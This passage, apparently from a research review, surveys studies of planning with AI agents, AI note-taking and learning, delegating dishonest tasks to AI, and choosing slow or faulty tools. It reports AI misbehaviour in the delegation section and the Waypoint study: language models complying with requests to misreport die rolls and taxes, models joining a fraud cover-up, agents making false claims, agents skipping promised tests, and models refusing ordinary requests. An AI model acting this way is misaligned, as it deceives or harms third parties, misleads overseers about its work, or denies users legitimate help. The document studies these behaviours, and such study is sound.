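The participants were crowd workers who earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan and each correct result. All the actions were simulated, so nobody risked losing $12,000 or missing a flight. The researchers also excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only people who could edit plans could produce low-quality ones, so the exclusion makes editing look slightly safer than it was.

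GPT-3.5-turbo was already old when the paper came out, and some of the failures were specific to that agent. A current agent would probably make both currency trades even if one step of the plan mentioned them together. Because each step allowed only one action, a user could also read the currency plan carefully and wrongly conclude that nothing was missing. Better models are less likely to have made plausible mistakes easier to spot.

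Perhaps the most important limitation is that participants did not write the requests. Someone planning their own holiday can add their preferences to a plan, such as visiting Kyoto rather than a theme park. The participants had no such preferences to contribute, so they could only look for errors.

### Planning together with an agent

Several later systems let people plan their own work with an agent, and some allow changes after the work has started. *Magentic-UI*, an open-source prototype from Microsoft, browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user and the agent first agree on a list of steps written in ordinary language. During the work, the user can interrupt the agent or take over the browser. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one for the user to approve.

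Cocoa mixes planning and execution further. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built it for scientists who keep their project notes in a shared document. Each step of a plan is assigned to either the agent or the researcher, and either can take any step. The agent might search for papers, for example, and the researcher could then remove the irrelevant ones, add two that a colleague recommended, and rewrite the rest of the plan based on the results. Being able to change the plan partway through would have helped in the currency task, where people discovered the missing trade too late to add a step.

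When people edit plans for their own tasks, they often do it to add preferences. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people use the system for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven edited plans to fit their own tastes. Five found the plans wordy or thought single steps contained too much, and three were disappointed that the agent had not adopted their changes. Three people trusted results without being sure how the agent had got them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to describe the same sessions, adds that all 12 worked for a large technology company, so less experienced users might check even less.

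People also leave most of a plan alone. In a lab study of Cocoa, 16 researchers edited about a third of the steps. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, gave 24 spreadsheet users an agent that asked questions and then proposed a plan. Only ten changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly. The 24 users were much more willing to answer questions, and responded to 88 of the agent's 99. Answering a question such as "What period should the budget cover?" takes less work than noticing in a seven-step plan that the agent has assumed the wrong period. Some people may barely use the plan. Of 12 people interviewed for *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), four first read the agent's plan for a piece of writing, while five concentrated on the draft.

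### Does joint planning improve the result?

The largest reported gain comes from a test with simulated users. Mozannar and colleagues tested *Magentic-UI* on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Working alone, it completed 30.3%. With a second language model playing a user who had useful information about each task, it completed 51.9%, and it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

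This shows that a well-informed partner can help a lot with little effort, but it is weaker evidence about real people. The simulated user had a human-written solution to each task, with instructions not to reveal the answer. It would therefore rarely delete a necessary step because the step looked untidy, as a real person might. In 18% of tasks, the agent produced no final answer and the simulated user supplied it, which may account for part of the gain.

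In studies with real people, the benefits have mostly been in how the work feels. Researchers who tried Cocoa found it easier to steer than a chatbot with the same underlying model (median 4 against 3 on a five-point scale), but rated the two as equally useful. In the within-subject spreadsheet experiment, participants generally preferred planning first, especially when they were creating something new. Planning first led to fewer corrections afterwards but took slightly longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8), and the finished workbooks were similar. Fourteen of the 24 participants praised being able to edit the plan, including many who never edited it.

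That may be a benefit, since people can value control they seldom use. It could also make them feel safer than they are.

More time with a tool might change how people use it. Seven of the researchers who tried Cocoa in the lab went on to use it for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most had assigned every step to the agent, either out of curiosity or because they had little time. At home, they kept more of the work for themselves, such as close reading and deciding what was new about an idea. These seven had volunteered to continue, so they probably liked the system more than the average participant did.

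*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which sixteen people, most of them working developers, planned one new feature with the ordinary plan mode of a current coding agent (Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex) and another with Waypoint. Waypoint displays the agent's assumptions separately, lets users comment on particular parts of the plan, and attaches tests to each stage. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 without it. Participants asked for additional tests and evidence more often with Waypoint (20 requests against 6), and more often corrected or added to what the software should do (15 against 7).

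The agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help, and every result passed the researchers' tests of the required features. Another 16 runs without a plan also passed, so current agents may leave reviewers little to fix when a job is clearly described. But the tests were incomplete, and one program passed them all even though the agent had stopped before making the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

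Waypoint seemed to help with requests that the developers had added themselves. The agents carried out 31 of 33 such requests from Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 from ordinary plans. In most of the seven failures with ordinary plans, the agent had agreed to run tests or checks and then skipped them. The requests differed between the two groups, so the comparison is rough.

Felder and his co-authors also tested whether people understood what they were approving. Fifteen of the 16 said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, and they were more willing to let it go ahead unsupervised. Their scores on a three-question quiz were not significantly better, though with so few people and questions, the quiz could have missed a modest improvement. In separate interviews, five of ten software practitioners admitted accepting plans they did not fully understand,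 often because they expected to check the code later or could undo the changes. One said that reading a skipped section would have saved half an hour during deployment.

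## Lecture notes at three levels of AI help

Students who take notes in a lecture also want to understand it, and writing the notes may help them do that. If software writes the notes, the notes could get better while the student learns less. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* by giving 30 students a note-taking tool at three automation levels.

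Psychologists credit note-taking with two benefits. The first is encoding. Taking notes requires people to pay attention, pick out what matters and organize it, which helps them remember it. The second is storage, which lets them look things up later. More automation should improve storage, since software can cover the whole lecture, but it could leave students with very little encoding to do.

### The three versions

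The tool showed AI-generated text in a panel next to a text editor. Students could drag this text into their notes and edit it, type their own notes, or ignore the AI altogether.

| Version | What appeared in the panel | How often | What was left to the student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished notes | Structured notes, grouped by topic | Every one to two minutes | Very little, if the student wanted |
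| Short summaries | A brief summary of what the lecturer had just said | About every 15 seconds | Selecting, grouping and rewording |
| Transcript | The lecturer's words, in blocks of a sentence or so | Continuously | All of that, plus working out the main points |

The researchers used GPT-4o to prepare the summaries and the finished notes in advance, and checked them against the lectures. So the experiment did not test what happens when AI notes contain mistakes.

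The students were at the University of Michigan, and all had said they found note-taking difficult. Each watched three lectures of about nine minutes, by the same lecturer, on the uses and failings of language models, and used a different version of the tool for each lecture.

In a within-subject design like this, a student with a good memory raises the scores of all three versions, so differences between students affect the comparison much less, which matters with a sample of only 30. But students may improve with practice or get tired, so the researchers spread them across all six possible orders of the versions.

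Students could not pause or replay the lectures. After each one, they had a minute to tidy their notes and five minutes to take a closed-book test with two multiple-choice and three open questions. They then had another five minutes to correct their answers using their notes. The first score measures what they had learned, and the improvement measures what they could retrieve from their notes.

### The scores

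| Average score (standard deviation where reported) | Finished notes | Short summaries | Transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book test | 10.28 (3.75) | 13.88 (2.34) | 11.85 |
| After revising with notes | 12.12 (2.76) | 15.29 (2.99) | 13.29 |
| Improvement | 1.84 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

On the closed-book test, students scored 3.6 points higher with short summaries than with finished notes (p < 0.001), a large difference of more than one standard deviation. They scored 2.0 points higher with short summaries than with the transcript (p = 0.034). After revision, both differences were about the same size and still significant.

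It is less certain that finished notes were worse than a bare transcript. Chen and colleagues report a gap of 2.70 points on the closed-book test (p = 0.044), but this figure is for the first lecture only. Their statistical model allows the gap to differ between lectures, and its other coefficients put it at about 0.5 points for the second lecture and 1.7 for the third. The advantage of summaries over finished notes was more consistent, at 3 points or more for every lecture.

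The revision scores are more surprising. When students could look things up in finished notes, they still scored lower than they had from memory after using summaries, even though the finished notes covered the whole lecture in a clear order. Their scores did improve slightly more on revision with finished notes. One student had expected the notes to help but could not remember where anything was. People apparently need some grasp of a lecture to find their way around notes that somebody else has organised.

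### Why composing notes might help

Students added similar numbers of AI-written points to their notes in the summary and finished-note versions, but they changed 40% of the points from summaries and only 8% of those from finished notes. The amount they typed does not explain why they learned more from summaries. They typed an average of 87 words with summaries, 94 with finished notes and 110 with the transcript, and these differences were not significant.

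A student has to think about what a summary means and how it relates to the rest in order to reword it or move it under a different heading, but can paste in a finished note without thinking about it. Older research on reading supports this explanation. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, cite an experiment in which students who copied sentences word for word did worse on a test than those who summarised or paraphrased.

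Ten of the 30 students ignored the finished notes and wrote their own, while eight used only the AI's. If composing alone explained the results, the ten should have done fairly well, so comparing their scores with those of the eight would be a useful check. The versions also differed in timing. Finished notes arrived in large blocks, up to two minutes after the lecturer made the point, whereas a summary arrived while the student still had the sentence in mind. Delivering the same summaries two minutes late would show how much of the benefit came from timing.

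### The assistance dilemma

Chen and her co-authors present their result as a case of the assistance dilemma, a term from research on computer tutors, which teach subjects such as algebra with step-by-step feedback and hints. With too much help, pupils can finish an exercise without learning how to do it, but with too little they get stuck.

Effort seems to help students only when it goes into the material itself, so simply withholding help is not enough. Students rated the transcript much harder to read than the summaries or the finished notes (4.57 on a seven-point scale, against 3.07 and 2.93), and some were busy deciphering spoken language when they should have been listening.

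Learners may not notice when they are getting too much help. Despite the paper's title, students' ratings of how engaged they felt did not differ significantly between versions, nor did their ratings of overall mental effort. They agreed most strongly that reading the AI's text had improved their understanding when they used finished notes (5.23 out of 7), the version with the worst scores.

Finished notes also got the highest ratings for quality and for intention to use the tool again, and Chen and colleagues conclude that students preferred full automation. The ratings only partly support this, because finished notes rated significantly higher than the transcript but not significantly higher than the summaries. In interviews, some students wanted summaries for lectures full of difficult concepts and finished notes for courses where they would mostly revise later. Adaptable automation would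 let them do this, but it would help their learning only if they didn't always choose the easiest setting.

A larger study found a similar mismatch between preference and learning. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) had 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at schools in England study two passages, and tested them three days later. Pupils who took notes, with or without a chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who used only the chatbot. Most of them still preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. The study had no group that only read the passages, so it can't show whether using the chatbot was better than reading alone.

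Joshi and Vogel, however, compared six ways of adding notes to the margin of a document and found that the amount of AI involvement made no measurable difference to reading comprehension two hours later. In some methods the AI wrote a summary, while in others it set practice questions or gave feedback on what the reader had written. People felt more ownership of notes they had done more to write, but generally preferred the faster methods.

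One possible reason is that readers, unlike people at a live lecture, can slow down or reread a sentence. The documents were also only about 500 words long and easy enough for 13-year-olds, so the notes may not have mattered much. With six multiple-choice questions per document, the test could have missed a small effect.

### Sentences and paragraphs in writing

In an earlier experiment on writing, the middle level of help had the worst results. For *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues recruited 131 people through the health system of a US university, mostly staff and patients. In 2023, each participant wrote three short argumentative essays: one alone, one with suggestions for the next sentence, and one with suggestions for the next paragraph. GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, offered up to five suggestions at a time when the writer pressed a key.

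| Change compared with writing alone | Sentence suggestions | Paragraph suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality of the essay (1 to 7) | −0.29 | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with the essay (1 to 20) | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| Feeling of ownership (1 to 20) | −3.66 | −5.65 |

All six changes are statistically significant, although the two for quality are small. Paragraph suggestions also made people write faster, but sentence suggestions did not. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that sentence suggestions interrupt writers, who have to keep stopping to judge isolated fragments and then pick up the argument again.

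People who did not write regularly gained the most from paragraph suggestions, improving by 0.53 points. Regular writers gained 0.07 points. Professional writers showed no significant change, but there were only about seven of them.

These results are compatible with the lecture experiment because Chen and colleagues tested the students, while Dhillon and colleagues graded the essays without asking the writers to explain or defend their arguments afterwards. The paragraph suggestions could therefore have improved the essays even if the writers thought less about the question. That trade-off may suit someone who just needs a decent text, but probably not a student whose teacher set the essay to make them think.

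Dhillon and colleagues also report that quality dropped when people went from paragraph suggestions back to writing alone, which they interpret as a sign of overreliance. The evidence for this is weak. Their coefficient for essays written straight after the paragraph version is indistinguishable from zero (0.06, with a standard error of 0.15). The unaided essay also always came either first or straight after the paragraph version, and people tended to write best in their first essay, so a drop could reflect fading attention. Even a real drop within one session would more likely come from reduced effort than from lost skill.

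### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked more directly at skill. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All of them had written instructions and could search the web. Only half could also use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution if asked.

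Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI. Anthropic, the company behind the study, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others (Cohen's d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The programmers could set the automation level themselves through what they asked for. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

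| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 |
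| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the group without AI. This suggests that AI help does not have to reduce learning if people also use it to understand what they are doing. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious about Trio, and Anthropic acknowledges that the patterns do not establish cause and effect.

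The people in the bottom row were also at a kind of middle level, doing some of the work and having the assistant check it, yet they had the lowest scores and took the longest. Shen and Tamkin think that much of the learning came from running into errors and resolving them, so those who handed their errors to the assistant missed much of it. The typical programmer without AI hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging, a skill people need to check an agent's code.

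A middle level of AI help probably improves learning only if the part left to the person is the part they need to learn. Short summaries met this condition in the lecture experiment because the software transcribed the lecture and left the organising to the student. The amount of manual work is a poor guide to how much people learn. Students typed about as much with each version of the note-taking tool, and programmers who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

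Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since users do not have to work out what to ask. The tic-tac-toe experiment by Balepur and colleagues supports this expectation, as students who used an agent understood their code less well than those who used a limited chatbot.

### How long the effects last

Chen and colleagues tested students within minutes of the lecture, and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the tasks. Testing this early could overstate the harm, since a programmer who let the assistant write all the code might still learn how Trio works the following week, when something breaks. It could also understate the harm, because someone who half understood the first lecture of a course may get less out of the second.

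Early testing particularly understates the value of finished notes, because students revised their answers while the lecture was still fresh and had little need for a complete record. Before an exam two months later, when they have forgotten most of the lecture, full notes might help more than a shorter set with gaps. The three-day delay in the school experiment is some evidence that the benefit of taking notes lasts, but three days is short compared with a school year.

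These experiments also tested how well people learned something new, whereas the plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* were losing a skill they already had because they no longer used it. To measure that loss, researchers would have to test people's unaided work, let them use AI for months, test them again without it, and compare them with similar people who had kept working by hand.

Shen and Tamkin cite a study of consultants without technical training who could do better data science with AI, but could no longer do so when the AI was taken away. The consultants had not learned the skill by using the tool, but this does not mean they became worse at the work than before.

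## Delegating by rules, examples or a goal, and honesty

People who delegate a task to software choose how much of the method to specify. Someone doing their taxes can enter every figure, or ask for the smallest possible bill without looking too closely at how the software reaches it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the method to a machine.

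### The die-roll task

In this task, a participant sees the result of a die roll, reports it, and earns one US cent for each point reported. Someone who rolls a 1 and reports a 6 earns five extra cents. The sums are tiny, but earlier research has linked cheating in this task to fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

Study 1 randomly assigned 597 people in the US to report ten die rolls in one of four ways. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

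| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Honest (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | Reported each of the ten rolls | 95% |
| Rules | Told a program what to report for each of the six possible rolls | 75% |
| Examples | Chose the data for training a program: accurate reports, partly inflated ones, or all sixes | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

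Study 2, with 801 people, gave almost the same percentages. This time, people in the three groups with a program could choose to report in person instead, and the percentages cover only those who used the program. About half used it, whichever version they were offered. The researchers had expected more people to choose the examples and the dial than the rules.

People who chose to delegate in Study 2 cheated about as much as people who had to delegate in Study 1. If dishonest people had been especially keen to delegate, those who chose to do so should have cheated more. So the way of giving instructions probably changed what people did, rather than just attracting people who were going to cheat anyway.

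The percentages are not perfectly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would be honest 14% of the time, about the rate observed. But people did not set it at random. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, reports that between a third and a half of those who moved the dial away from accuracy went all the way to profit. Chance would put only a sixth of them there. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

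### Why a vague instruction might make cheating easier

The proposed explanation is that the dial lets people cheat without having to state the lie. People pass up dishonest gains partly because they do not want to see themselves as dishonest, or have others see them that way. To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the program to produce the false numbers, so they can tell themselves or others that they did not ask for a lie.

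The same thing could happen outside the laboratory. *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Airbnb host who would probably not call a meeting of other local hosts to push up prices, but might use pricing software that has the same effect.

When people delegated by rules, honesty fell from 95% to 75%, even though anyone who cheated had to spell out the lie. Moral cost of this kind does not explain the drop, which the researchers had not expected. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of them, Zoe Rahwan suggests that delegating is itself a buffer, and compares it to sending a drone to shoplift. Cheating by rule may also be easier because people do it once, in advance, whereas someone who reports the rolls themselves has to lie again after each one.

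Engelmann and her co-authors, two of whom had also worked on the original study, studied the dial more closely. All 788 participants used it, but in versions that differed in two ways. Half could see a table of ten example rolls, with the ten reports the program would make at each setting below them. Separately, half had a dial with ends labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

The table made no significant difference to the settings people chose. They did use it, trying out 7.5 settings on average compared with 2.8 without it, and it helped them predict their earnings. The labels mattered much more:

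| | "Accuracy" and "profit" | "Honesty" and "cheating" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose full honesty | 11% | 30% |
| Chose maximum cheating | 31% | 20% |
| Average bonus (35p if honest, 60p at most) | 51p | 46p |

Participants who had seen the false reports in advance cheated just as much. This counts against one version of the deniability explanation, in which people cheat because they can avoid knowing what the machine will do. Participants were more reluctant when they had to choose an option called cheating.

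Many participants may not have thought "maximize profit" was wrong. It was one of the settings offered in a paid study, and participants rated high settings as more acceptable when the labels were neutral. Some of the dishonesty with the original dial may therefore come from people who took the label as permission. Köbis and colleagues tried other labels, "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results, but those labels do not mention honesty either. The word "cheating" might also have reduced cheating partly by revealing what the researchers were studying.

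The labels probably don't fully explain the dishonesty, though. Even when the dial was labeled with "honesty" and "cheating", only 30% of people were fully honest, compared with the 95% who were honest when they reported in person in the earlier study.

### Requests in ordinary language

Most people now instruct AI in words. In Study 3, 390 participants did the die-roll task themselves and wrote instructions for a person and for a chatbot to do it for them. Some hinted at what they wanted. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who told the delegate to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

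About a quarter of the instructions were requests for some cheating, based on what the writers later said they had wanted. Independent raters put the share at 40%. People asked for slightly more cheating from the chatbot than from the person, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

The writers' own figure is close to the result for rules and far below the result for the dial. This doesn't fit the moral-cost explanation well, since a written request can be as vague as a dial. It may matter that nobody offered the writers a ready-made phrase like "maximize profit". They had also just watched videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions, which would make it harder to overlook what a vague request meant.

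People also used human delegates to distance themselves from selfish choices long before chatbots. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes an experiment in which people who could choose someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a delegate based on its past die-roll reports, participants similarly preferred dishonest delegates, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

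### Whether the delegate goes along with it

Köbis and his co-authors gave the written instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The human delegates could earn up to 50 cents for doing what the writer wanted. When the writer asked for honesty, people and GPT-4 nearly always complied. When the writer asked for full cheating, 42% of the human delegates complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The gap remained when people received the instructions meant for GPT-4 and GPT-4 received those meant for people.

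About 14% of the instructions asked for full cheating. At that rate, human delegates would cheat fully in about 6 of 100 jobs, and GPT-4 in about 13 with the same instructions. If AI also leads people to delegate more often, the total would rise further.

Study 4 replaced the die task with a tax return task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross. They could keep everything they earned by declaring nothing. The researchers excluded 257 people whose instructions made no sense, mostly because they had misunderstood the task, and analyzed the remaining 695.

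This time, people did ask the machine to cheat slightly more. They wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for a human delegate. The difference is statistically significant, but independent raters who read the instructions did not detect it.

A working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues shows what the delegates did when someone asked them to declare nothing:

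| Delegate | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

The paper emphasises the last column, where the machine complied more than twice as often. But people and the machine were equally likely to be completely honest, so the tax study does not show that people are more likely than machines to refuse to cheat. The difference was that people who cheated usually hid only part of the income, whereas the machine usually hid all of it. Some of the human delegates may have been limiting the harm to the Red Cross. Delegates were paid for correctly guessing how much the writer wanted to hide, so others may have guessed wrong.

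### Telling the model not to cheat

The researchers also gave the requests for full cheating to three newer models. With no added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. In the tax study, all four complied with most of the requests, but less often than in the die-roll task.

Köbis and colleagues then added one of three messages. A general one said that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. A more specific one said that reporting the die roll inaccurately was dishonest. The strictest was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, which holds a company's standing instructions to the model, or at the end of the user's request.

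The strict message at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the die-roll task, it was the only one that stopped the three newer models from mostly complying, while any of the messages was enough for GPT-4. In the tax task, the milder messages at the end of the request also produced mostly honest reports, except with Llama.

Rahwan points out that a user who wants to cheat has no reason to forbid it, but a company could have its software add the prohibition automatically, as the researchers did. A harder problem is that someone has to write a prohibition for each task. This is feasible for tax software, where the ways of cheating are fairly well known, but much less feasible for a general assistant.

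### Newer models

The compliance rates depend on the age of the language models, but the results for rules, examples and the dial do not, because the programs in Studies 1 and 2 were a few simple calculations. All four language models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the die-roll study with 2026 models. The most similar recent tests give mixed results.

In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve went along with the cover-up in at least half of the runs. The four that resisted were GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had readily misreported dice rolls, so whether a model will lie over five cents is apparently a poor guide to how it will respond to a serious crime.

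Other models refuse too much. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how models respond to requests for help getting around rules. Models gave usable advice in 4.2% of ordinary cases and in 24.6% of cases where the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority. These requests were openly about breaking a rule, which a model may recognise more easily than a false number in a form.

An agent that refuses open requests to deceive might still come up with a deception itself when given a vague goal. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Four of 20 agents running on Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims, as did 2 of 20 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 41 of 140 on models that anyone can download. Another 66 of those 140 misled others without saying anything specific that was false. The experiment did not compare agents with people,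 so it cannot show whether a human with the same job would have been more honest. But it suggests that a user with a current agent could benefit from a deception they never asked for.

If that happened, it would be hard to tell what the user had intended. Rahwan notes that a log might record the request to maximise profit, but the user could have meant those words as an innocent goal or as a hint.

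### How much of this is about the automation level?

The rules, the examples and the dial were all around step 7 on the ten-step automation scale, because the program made all ten reports without asking for approval. The three differ more clearly if choosing an action is separated from carrying it out, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed. With rules, the participant chose every number and the program only filled them in, whereas with the dial the program also chose the numbers.

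The fall in honesty from 75% to 15% coincided with a rise in automation, but the interfaces also differed in other ways. Writing six rules takes more thought than turning a dial, and cheating was described as profit only on the dial. Engelmann and colleagues consider the interfaces too different to identify the cause. The drop from 95% to 75% is somewhat easier to interpret, because people who reported in person and people who wrote rules both had to specify any false numbers themselves. It suggests that automating just the last step, entering the number, can make people less honest.

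None of the studies included an approval prompt. A program set to maximise profit could ask, "The die showed 3. Report 6?" and wait for an answer. If people cheat more with a dial because they never have to state the lie, ten such prompts should restore some honesty. Engelmann's experiment gives a reason to expect a smaller effect, since people saw a row of false reports in a table and went ahead anyway. But those were example rolls, and nobody had to approve each one.

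The small stakes are another limit. The most anyone could gain by cheating on the dice was 25 cents. With a real tax return, people might be more careful because they could be fined, or more tempted because the sum is larger. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* used $10, which participants divided between themselves and a stranger. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT even though it took much longer, and they gave the stranger significantly less than the others did. This fits the idea that delegation makes selfishness feel less wrong, but people who already planned to give less may have been more likely to choose ChatGPT.

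Delegation can also make people behave better. The 2022 paper on the collective risk dilemma found this, as its title indicates, in a game where group members must together contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. In that game, a person who asks a machine to pursue a good result for the group also benefits personally, whereas in the die-roll task, all people could gain by delegating was money they had not earned.

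Köbis and colleagues recommend always letting people do a task themselves, perhaps as the default. In both Study 3 and Study 4, 74% of participants said they would rather do similar tasks themselves in future. That option would probably prevent some cheating, given how honest people were when they reported their own dice rolls. But the preference was strongest among people who had been honest, so people who cheat would make up a larger share of those who kept delegating.

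## Choosing whether to hand a task to a slow or faulty tool

Adjustable automation helps only if people choose the setting well. If the only goal is to finish quickly, researchers can calculate the best choice. *To Use or Not to Use* (Qiao, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the design-software company Autodesk, compared people's choices with the ones that would have been fastest.

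### When a tool saves time

A tool saves time when the wait for its output, plus the repair time the user can expect, is less than the time the job takes by hand:

*W* + *p* × *R* < *M*

Here *W* is the wait, *p* is the chance that the output contains an error, *R* is the time needed to repair it, and *M* is the time the task takes by hand.

Suppose a job takes 60 seconds by hand, the tool gets it wrong 30% of the time, and a repair takes 100 seconds. (All these figures are invented.) The expected repair time is 0.3 × 100 = 30 seconds, so the tool pays only if the wait is under 30 seconds. With other error rates, the limit moves:

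| Chance of an error | Expected repair time | The tool pays if the wait is under |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 30% | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 60% or more | 60 seconds or more | Never pays |

The rule is about averages. With a 30% chance of error and a 10-second wait, the job takes 10 seconds seven times in ten and 110 seconds the other three. The average is 40 seconds, which is faster than working by hand, but a user who has just spent 110 seconds may doubt that the tool saves time.

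A user who can discard a bad result and start again by hand never needs to spend more than 60 seconds on a repair. The expected repair time then falls to 18 seconds, so the tool saves time on average if the wait is under 42 seconds.

### Painting by numbers

Participants in the Autodesk experiment copied a small pixelated picture, such as a duck, by colouring 225 squares with the number keys. They could also wait for the computer to fill in the whole grid and then correct its mistakes. The researchers simulated this tool without AI so that they could set the wait anywhere from 0 to 210 seconds and the share of wrong squares from 0 to 75%. With four colours, choosing at random would also get about 75% of the squares wrong.

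The 508 participants each did one picture by hand and one with the tool, whose wait and error rate they knew. They then gave the longest wait they would accept if the error rate stayed the same, and the highest error rate they would accept if the wait stayed the same. They were told to finish as fast as possible, and their pay was fixed, so working slowly earned them nothing extra. Their answer about the wait determined whether they got a tool for a third picture.

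Because everyone had worked both by hand and with the tool, Qiao and colleagues could calculate each person's best limits on waits and errors from that person's own speed. One participant took 180 seconds by hand and 50 seconds to fix a grid with 35% of the squares wrong. They should have accepted any wait up to 130 seconds for such a grid, but their limit was 45. The tool available for their third picture had a 60-second wait, so they had to do it by hand, which at the same speeds would take 70 seconds longer than using the tool. They were also too strict about errors, accepting at most 10% wrong squares with a 150-second wait when they would have broken even at 21%.

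### Impatience and overreliance

Qiao and colleagues call the two kinds of mistake the "gulf of impatience" and the "gulf of overreliance". In the first, people turn down a tool that would have saved them time. In the second, they use a tool when working by hand would have been faster. For each combination of wait time and error rate, they compared the percentage of people who chose the tool with the percentage who should have.

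People mostly chose well when the tool was both fast and accurate, or both slow and inaccurate. The mistakes were concentrated in between:

| | Asked how long they would wait | Asked how many errors they would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too impatient | Waits of 25–100 seconds with 5–15% errors | Waits of 0–30 seconds with 10–50% errors |
| Too reliant | Waits of 0–25 seconds with 50–75% errors | Waits of 120–210 seconds with 0–10% errors |

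People undervalued tools that were moderately good in both speed and accuracy, and overvalued tools that were very good in one and bad in the other. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a fast but inaccurate tool is tempting because it helps people get started, and that people trust an accurate tool enough to put up with a long wait.

The evidence for impatience is stronger than the evidence for overreliance. Both areas of overreliance are at the bottom of the answer scale, one near zero wait and the other near zero errors. Someone who would never use a tool with 70% errors may have answered "0 seconds", which counted as choosing the tool if there was no wait. The two questions also gave conflicting results for fast tools with many errors, which people seemed too keen to use when asked about waiting but mostly too reluctant to use when asked about errors.

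The comparison is also based on the number of people rather than the number of seconds lost, so someone who turns down a tool that would have saved two seconds counts as much as someone who turns down one that would have saved seventy. A large gulf therefore does not necessarily mean a large loss of time.

### How people decided

Of the participants, 66.7% said they had estimated how long each method would take, 39.4% used a gut feeling about what was tolerable, and 26.6% mentioned fun or effort. One of those who used a gut feeling compared the wait to a 30-second YouTube advert. Many people combined these strategies, and none of the strategies made much difference to how well people chose.

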